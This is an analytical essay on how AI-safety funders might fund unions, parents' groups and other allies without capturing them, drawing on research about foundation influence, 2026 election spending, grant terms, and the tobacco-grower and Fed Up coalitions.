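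Robert Allen had reached a harsher conclusion in 1969. According to Francis, he argued that Ford Foundation money moved the Congress of Racial Equality from Black power toward Black capitalism. Both findings can be right, because one organization may change its aims while the wider movement keeps them.

Suzanne Staggenborg's research on abortion-rights groups, which the slides also summarize, found that professional staff tend to introduce formal membership lists and voting rules, which help an organization survive when conditions are bad. They also make coalitions easier to join and move the organization toward conventional tactics, such as lobbying.

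A catastrophic-risk funder who needs partners for ten years might welcome these changes. A union would change little because it already has elected officers and paid staff, but a group that bereaved parents run from their homes could change a great deal, and might lose the anger and personal testimony that made legislators listen.

### Corporate grants and comments on federal rules

Bertrand and colleagues studied what happens after a company's foundation makes a grant. They matched grants from the foundations of the largest American companies with nearly a million comments that organizations submitted on proposed federal rules between 2003 and 2016. They looked at 11,002 nonprofits that had received such a grant and commented on at least one rule.

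Each case in the data is one company and one nonprofit in one year. Both commented on the same rule in only 0.175 percent of cases. The table shows how much more often this happened in the year of a grant or the year after, using increasingly strict comparisons.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The year only | 1.167 |
| How active each company and nonprofit usually is | 0.727 |
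| How often that particular pair usually overlaps | 0.133 |
| The same, plus each organization's activity that year | 0.080 |

Bertrand and colleagues prefer the third comparison, in which the increase of 0.133 points is 76 percent of the average rate. The strictest comparison gives 46 percent. The estimate in the first row is almost nine times as large as the one in the third, so most of the overlap comes from lasting differences between pairs. A company and a nonprofit it funds are therefore more likely than other pairs to comment on the same rules even in years without a recent grant, although earlier grants may have helped create that pattern. Most corporate giving has no such link, since the average company gave only about 8 percent of its donations to nonprofits that commented on the same rules.

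The timing suggests that the grants also have some effect of their own. Under the strictest comparison, grants that came after the comments did not predict overlap. The text of the company's and the nonprofit's comments also became more similar after a grant, but only by 6 percent of a standard deviation, and the statistical evidence for that change is borderline.

Agencies seemed to pay more attention to a company when one of its recent grantees had also commented. In those cases, their explanations of the final rule were more similar to the company's comment, by 16 percent of a standard deviation. Agencies that usually name commenters also cited the company about a third more often.

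Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may sell their comments, or companies may give money to nonprofits that already agree with them and could not otherwise afford to comment. The second is less troubling, but an agency that doesn't know about the grant will still give the comment too much weight. Some cases fit the first explanation. The NAACP's Florida conference received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light, then submitted comments copied from the company's lobbying materials.

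It is hard to say how far these results apply to other foundations. A catastrophic-risk funder has no product for an agency to regulate, and its grants have a different purpose. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* that only 6.3 percent of corporate giving may be politically motivated, so the average grant in the later study probably had little to do with policy. A grant that pays a union to work on AI bills should produce far more overlap, because the funder is paying for that work. The overlap would show capture only if the union also began to say things it did not believe, and the later study's evidence on that question is weak.

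### How large a share creates dependence

None of these studies identifies a share of the budget at which a group becomes dependent on a funder. A group can also give in to a funder's terms before it receives any money. The NAACP's legal defense fund held $1,068 in 1924, and the grant under discussion in 1930 was about 94 times that amount. White accepted Ernst's terms because no other donor was offering anything similar.

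For a group that already has a grant, a rough test is whether it could survive losing the money for as long as it would take to find another donor:

largest safe share = months of spending held in reserve ÷ months needed to replace the grant

Suppose a child-safety group spends $50,000 a month, has $100,000 in reserve and would need nine months to replace a lost funder. Its reserve covers two months of spending, so it can safely take at most two-ninths of its budget, or 22 percent, from one funder. If one funder supplied half the budget and left, the reserve would last only four months. A group with six months of spending in reserve could take up to two-thirds. These are upper limits, since a group at its limit would have spent its whole reserve by the time new money arrived.

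The calculation assumes that the group would keep all its staff. If the grant pays only for one new policy officer and then ends, the group loses that position but keeps everything else. The danger is greater if the grant pays the rent and the director's salary.

Unions funded by dues are much less vulnerable to a funder's influence. A union that collects $40 million a year in dues could lose a $400,000 grant, 1 percent of that income, without much difficulty. But the grant might pay for everyone at the union who works on AI. The union's president could then criticize the funder freely, while the staff who brief her on AI would have reason not to.

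### Signs that a group has kept its own line

An observer could start with how many hours the group spends on its older work. Suppose a child-safety group spends 1,000 hours a year on school software, then receives a grant for 2,000 hours on testing AI models before release. If it keeps up those 1,000 hours, the grant has added to its work, even though school software is now only a third of the total. If the older work falls to 400 hours, the grant has displaced more than half of it. Counting subjects in board minutes, as Francis did, can make these two cases look alike.

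Disagreement with the funder is a stronger sign that a grantee has kept its own priorities. A child-safety group has kept them if it still opposes a bill that takes away families' right to sue, even though its funder would accept that in exchange for tests of AI models for pandemic risk. A lack of disagreement is weaker evidence that the money changed the group's position, because the funder probably chose a group that already agreed with it on most things.

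Researchers could also adapt Bertrand and colleagues' method by comparing a group's letters on AI bills before and after a grant with those of similar groups that received none. If the grantee's letters moved closer to the funder's, the researchers would still have to check whether the group had changed its position or just hired someone who knew the technical vocabulary.

A union's procedures make its independence easier to judge. If delegates debate AI at a convention and pass a resolution, the position belongs to the members. An outsider can't tell whether the members share a position stated only by a policy officer whose salary the funder pays.

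### When grantees change the funder

Grantees can also influence funders, and the Garland Fund's priorities changed through its dealings with the NAACP. In 1924 the Fund ranked labor organizations first among its priorities and minority rights third. By 1930 Johnson's committee was telling the board that more money for unions would be "like pouring water down a sink" and urging it to devote the rest of the Fund to Black Americans' rights. Johnson helped persuade the Fund to pay for the NAACP's campaign, though Ernst helped decide which rights the NAACP would fight for.

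The sociologist Herbert Haines found that moderate Black organizations in the later civil-rights movement received more money as other groups became more militant. This suggests that donors reacted to the radicals by supporting the moderates.

A catastrophic-risk funder might learn from its grantees. Parents who have reported a dangerous chatbot know how companies treat such reports, and their experience could help the funder design a better incident-reporting law. Talking with them might also persuade the funder's staff to move money from pandemic prevention to work on companion chatbots, which would dilute the funder's own program.

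Outside groups received at most about 2 percent of the money counted for 2025, so being grantees gives them little influence over these funders. Johnson had more influence over the Garland Fund because he sat on its board and helped write its plans. A parents' advocate or union official who helped choose a catastrophic-risk funder's grants would be in a similar position.

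## Choosing and designing the grants

A grant can be a poor use of a catastrophic-risk funder's money even if the grantee keeps its own priorities. The funder has to compare the grant with other uses of the money, including laboratory research, lobbying by safety groups and election campaigns.

### A decision rule

The value of a campaign for a law can be estimated by multiplying three numbers:

value = chance of passage × safety content × expected life

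Safety content is the share of the funder's preferred safety rules that the law would contain, from 0 to 1. Expected life is how many years the rules would stay in force. One unit of value is therefore one year with all of the preferred rules in force. A partner can lower the safety content through its demands and the chance of passage through its vetoes.

The net value of a grant is the campaign's value with the grant, minus its value without the grant, minus the expected damage to the funder's other work from a scandal. That expected damage is the chance that the grant causes a scandal multiplied by the damage the scandal would do, measured in the same units as the campaign's value. The funder should make the grant only if its net value is higher than that of the best other use of the money.

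Suppose, using invented numbers, that a federal bill on testing and incident reports has a 10 percent chance of passing, contains all the rules the funder wants and would last five years, so its value is 0.50. The funder has $400,000 and two possible allies. One is a small parents' group that supports the bill but has nobody to work on it. The other is a large union federation that has never taken a position on AI testing. It will campaign for the bill if the new testing office also inspects workplace software, which would take up 40 percent of the office's staff.

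| | No grant | Parents' group | Union federation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passage | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| Safety content | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Expected life | 5 years | 5 years | 6 years |
| Value of the campaign | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Gain from the grant | – | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Expected cost of exposure | – | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Net value of the grant | – | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The funder could also give the $400,000 to a safety advocacy group, which would raise the chance of passage to 12 percent without changing the bill. That is worth 0.10. The parents' group is a better choice, and funding the federation is worse than leaving the money unspent.

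The first case depends on the chance of passage. If the parents' group raised it only to 14 percent, the grant's net value would fall to 0.08 and the advocacy group would be the better choice. The second case depends on safety content. If the federation had settled for a tenth of the office's staff, its grant would have been worth 0.26, the most of the three.

Both examples assume that the ally would do nothing without the money. If the parents' group would have campaigned anyway, the grant would add nothing and leave the funder with only the downside of exposure.

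They also assume that the grant has a large effect, but $400,000 rarely raises a bill's chance of passage by six percentage points. Dilution makes the bill less valuable even if it would have passed without the grant, so a small increase in the chance of passage justifies only a little dilution. A grant that raises the chance from 10 to 16 percent is still worthwhile, before counting any harm from exposure, if the bill loses a third of its safety content. A grant that raises it from 10 to 10.6 percent does net harm if the bill loses more than about 6 percent. Small grants therefore make sense only with allies who ask for almost no changes to the bill, though small allies are seldom strong enough to demand many.

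### Research and the field's own advocates

Technical research can reduce the danger without a vote in Congress, and it carries little risk of scandal. It also makes laws more valuable, because Congress can require a test only after somebody has invented it. But the $400,000 for the parents' group is less than 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving recommended for Redwood Research over two years, so losing that amount would hardly affect Redwood.

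The comparison changes if the funder is short of staff time. Suppose the parents' grant takes a grantmaker 80 hours and a $10 million research grant takes 160. The research grant distributes $62,500 per hour of staff time and the parents' grant $5,000, so each dollar to the parents would have to do more than twelve times as much good to justify the same staff time. A funder can reduce this disadvantage by paying someone who already knows parents' groups to choose among them.

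Safety advocacy groups share the funder's goals and know the bills in detail, but legislators expect them to support AI regulation, so their endorsement is weak evidence of what voters think. They are the better choice when a legislator wants to know what a provision would do, but an ally is better when she doubts that her constituents care about it.

### Elections

American law bars private foundations from campaigning for candidates, so elections are a competing use of money mainly for individual donors and advocacy nonprofits. By mid-October 2026, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races, according to Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026).

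Part of the money went through the Guardrails Alliance, which by then had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and a linked nonprofit. According to Constantin, that was more than twice what it had at its June launch but less than the $15 million it hoped for. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the alliance's donors include AI company employees, the American Federation of Teachers and a union of university professors.

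Curi calls it an AI safety group, but Gage puts it among the "AI Populists", who object mainly to who controls AI and want to make it politically damaging to accept the industry's money. A catastrophic-risk donor who gives to the group is funding that campaign against industry money, and a politician can refuse the money without committing to anything on pathogen tests.

The November results look good for the safety side, but they are hard to interpret.

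| Group | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, which wants stronger AI rules | More than $63 million spent, by its own count | 10 of its 17 candidates won |
| Leading the Future, which wants light rules | At least $54 million spent | 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled |
| Guardrails Alliance | $11.7 million raised by mid-October | All five candidates it opposed in the general election lost |

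The figures for the first two groups come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Trackers that count only reported spending for or against candidates give lower totals. Leading the Future's success rate is high mostly because it chose safe seats, since it lost all three competitive general-election races it entered.

Four of the Guardrails Alliance's five targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The fifth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and a Democratic wave can't explain his defeat. The alliance also spent $300,000 supporting his opponent, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But this is only one race, and Gomez may have had other problems.

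The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Public First spent about $15 million to support Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan notes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Even a win would have gained only a stronger advocate in place of a sympathetic one. Public First spent three times as much on that primary as the Future of Life Institute set aside for its whole program with unions, parents and churches.

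Direct gifts to candidates are much smaller but more useful per dollar, because a campaign can spend them on whatever it needs. Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 this way by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026).

Timing now favors grants to allies over election spending. The members elected in November will decide the fate of AI bills in 2027 and 2028, and more campaign money can influence them only through the threat of spending in the next election. That threat may be weaker than their fear of voters. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective said members would be more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters on AI than of pro-AI spending, according to NDTV Profit. A parents' group with organizers in the right states can tell those members which bill their voters want.

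### Terms of the grant

Each term of a grant protects the funder or the grantee against a particular danger, and each has a cost.

| Term | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| General support | The funder's subject crowding out the group's older work | The group may spend the money on something else |
| Project grant | Money drifting away from the agreed work | The group has less freedom, and other donors may withdraw |
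| Cap on the funder's share of the budget | Dependence on one donor | The group grows more slowly |
| Disclosure before the first joint statement | A reporter revealing the money later | Opponents can attack from the start |
| A panel from the constituency choosing recipients | The funder picking only groups that already agree with it | The funder loses some control |
| Written points of agreement | Quarrels over what each side promised | Drafting takes time and may reveal disagreements |
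| Written freedom to disagree | Silence when renewal is near | The group may oppose a deal the funder wants |
| Notice before exit | Sudden layoffs | The funder has to keep money in reserve |

General support works best when the group already wants what the funder wants. The Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation supported the Model Alliance, a nonprofit that helped pass a New York law giving fashion models control over digital replicas of themselves. This account may be biased toward the funders, since it comes from *In the Face-Off Against AI, Funders Need to Have Workers' Backs* (2025), a Chronicle of Philanthropy opinion piece by the heads of two foundations, one of them Omidyar. But models had an obvious reason to want that law, no matter who funded the campaign.

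When the shared interest is narrower, a funder could make a project grant for one policy officer and add a smaller sum as general support. The project grant keeps someone working on AI, and the general support protects the group's other work. The cap should depend on how long the group could survive on its reserves without the funder, as calculated earlier.

Disclosing its donors does a group less harm than having them exposed, but safety groups don't always disclose. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action, the nonprofit behind Public First, passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs from donors it would not name. Leading the Future named its donors, although it also funds a nonprofit that doesn't have to. Transformer noted the irony that Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy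 issue. A union or parents' group that joined Public First Action's campaigns would have to answer for donors it couldn't identify.

A funder that promises notice before ending a grant has to reserve money it could otherwise give away. If it has ten grants of $300,000 a year and promises twelve months' notice on each, it has to keep $3 million available. The Future of Life Institute's one-year commitments avoid the need for this reserve but don't give grantees the protection of notice.

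### The tobacco growers and the health groups

An agreement between American tobacco growers and health groups shows several of these terms in use. The two sides began talking in Kentucky and Virginia in 1994, with help from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health foundation that had started working on tobacco addiction three years earlier. This account comes from *The Changing Political Environment for Tobacco* by Reeve (1999), who directed the project. As late as 1997, a prominent health advocate insisted that there was no common ground.

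On 16 March 1998, more than 40 organizations released a statement of ten principles, five on farming and five on health. The growers agreed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should regulate tobacco products and that the law should keep them from anyone under 18. The health groups agreed to keep the federal program that limited the tobacco supply and set a minimum price, which suited them because it kept tobacco leaf expensive. They also said that they did not want to ban tobacco for adults and that the FDA's authority should not extend to farms. Both sides wanted part of any increase in the tobacco tax to help farming communities.

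The foundation's money helped start a conversation four years before there was a statement to sign, which made it hard to claim that the foundation had bought the growers' signatures. The participants assumed from the beginning that many of their differences were irreconcilable, so neither side expected the other to change its mind about smoking. A related proposal gave farmers at least 51 percent of the seats on the local councils that would decide how to spend transition money.

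Critics attacked it anyway, and a lobbyist for the Kentucky Farm Bureau called it "an unholy alliance". But the growers' leaders held views close to their members', unlike the evangelical pastors who signed the 2006 climate statement. *Tobacco Producers, Health Groups Unite To Fight Youth Smoking* (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 1998) reports a poll of 400 Kentucky farmers in which 74 percent supported a minimum age of 18 with identification checks, and 83 percent wanted companies to give accurate information about ingredients. The coalition published the poll, so it had reason to choose favorable questions.

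The health groups kept their side of the bargain. In May 1998 they and the growers ran joint newspaper advertisements that asked the Senate to protect farmers in its tobacco bill, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Farmers, Public Health Community Urge Protections For Tobacco Growers* (1998). The bill failed the next month. In 1999 Virginia's legislators voted unanimously to put half of the state's money from a national settlement with cigarette companies into tobacco communities and a tenth into preventing youth smoking.

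In 2004 Congress paid tobacco growers to give up their production quotas, but it dropped the FDA provisions that the Senate had attached. The growers therefore got their largest demand five years before the health groups got theirs, in a June 2009 law. Some health advocates disliked that law. In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) objected that it gave tobacco interests seats on a committee advising the FDA and let companies present their products as government-regulated.

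Nobody can say how much the agreement contributed to progress on tobacco. An independent assessment commissioned by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (2011) concluded that it was impossible to assign anyone a definite share of the credit. But the relationship outlasted all the bills. Participants met again in November 2018 to update the principles, according to IEN (2019), a mediation institute at the University of Virginia.

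AI groups could improve on the text by writing down what each side will do after it gets the part it wanted. For example, if Congress passes a law on companion chatbots first, the parents' group that wanted it should already have agreed on how much it will still help to pass the bill on pathogen tests.

### The Fed Up campaign

Fed Up began in 2014 as a coalition of community groups and unions, run by the Center for Popular Democracy, a network of organizing groups. The coalition wanted the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates low until the recovery reached Black and low-wage workers. Its members traveled to the annual meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to describe their search for work.

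Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supplied a large part of Fed Up's money and published its reasons for the grants. It had concluded that central banks tended to tolerate too much unemployment. It thought the campaign probably wouldn't change monetary policy, but that the benefits would be very large if it did. In terms of the decision rule, it accepted a small change in the chance of success because the possible benefit was so large. There was little dilution, because the organizers and the funder wanted the same thing from the Fed. Fed Up's other demands, such as more diverse leadership at the regional reserve banks, didn't interfere with the one on interest rates.

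In August 2020 the Fed announced that low unemployment alone would no longer be a reason to raise rates. Many economists had argued for such a change, and several years of low inflation had made it easier, so the campaign deserves only some of the credit. Inflation then rose above 9 percent in 2022, and the Fed raised rates quickly. Events can make a policy less suitable even when the funder and grantee agree on it, which is a good reason to set a date for reviewing any written agreement.

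Fed Up is a precedent for grants on whistleblower protection at AI companies, where employees and the funder want the same law. It is a weaker precedent for paying nurses to campaign for pathogen tests, because the jobless workers at Jackson Hole were speaking about their own lives, while few nurses have experienced an engineered pandemic.

### One vehicle or many

After settling on good terms, a funder must still decide how many organizations to support. Leicht expects employees of AI companies to have far more money to give away once those companies go public, and he worries that it will all flow through a handful of groups. Each group is bound by its past commitments, so donors who disagree with its tactics have no other group to fund. He thinks a conservative presidential candidate, a pro-technology moderate and a left-wing populist would each listen to a different kind of safety organization.

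He also argues that a few large vehicles make an easy target. When a super PAC announces that it will elect a champion of its cause, its opponents gain a reason to defeat that candidate, and can do so for much less money. The New York primary fits his account, since Leading the Future spent a little over half as much as Public First and got the result it wanted. But having separate organizations doesn't always prevent these contests. Leading the Future backed Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and the Guardrails Alliance opposed both.

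Leicht considers the argument that donors should unite behind the existing coalition because Democrats will probably write any technology law, and no Democrat can risk fighting unions, child-safety groups and public opinion at once. He replies that each extra dollar achieves less once a group has persuaded a few politicians to care, and that most of the money then goes into expensive elections.

Concentrating grants also reduces overhead. Suppose a donor has $10 million and each organization needs $1 million a year for managers, lawyers and accountants. One organization would have $9 million left for campaigning, while five would have $5 million between them. The five would have to achieve more than 1.8 times as much with each campaign dollar to come out ahead.

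They could do that if their endorsements were independent, because a legislator learns more from the support of several different kinds of groups than from that of one large group. But five organizations that depend on Coefficient Giving look like a single organization to a reporter. Leicht's plan therefore needs separate donors as well as separate organizations. He suggests that future donors announce early what they would like to support, so that experienced people can start building the organizations now.

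Unions, churches and parents' groups already have members, reputations and overhead budgets, which his new organizations would lack. Paying for one policy officer at each of five such groups may cost less than founding five new ones, and legislators have already heard of the existing groups. Each group can also act without the others' consent, unlike the members of a coalition with vetoes.

Separate grants make the most sense while nobody knows which AI bill will advance in 2027 or which senators will decide its fate. Once a committee chair schedules a vote, the groups that support the bill gain more from sharing one list of undecided senators and one person who answers questions about the bill's text.
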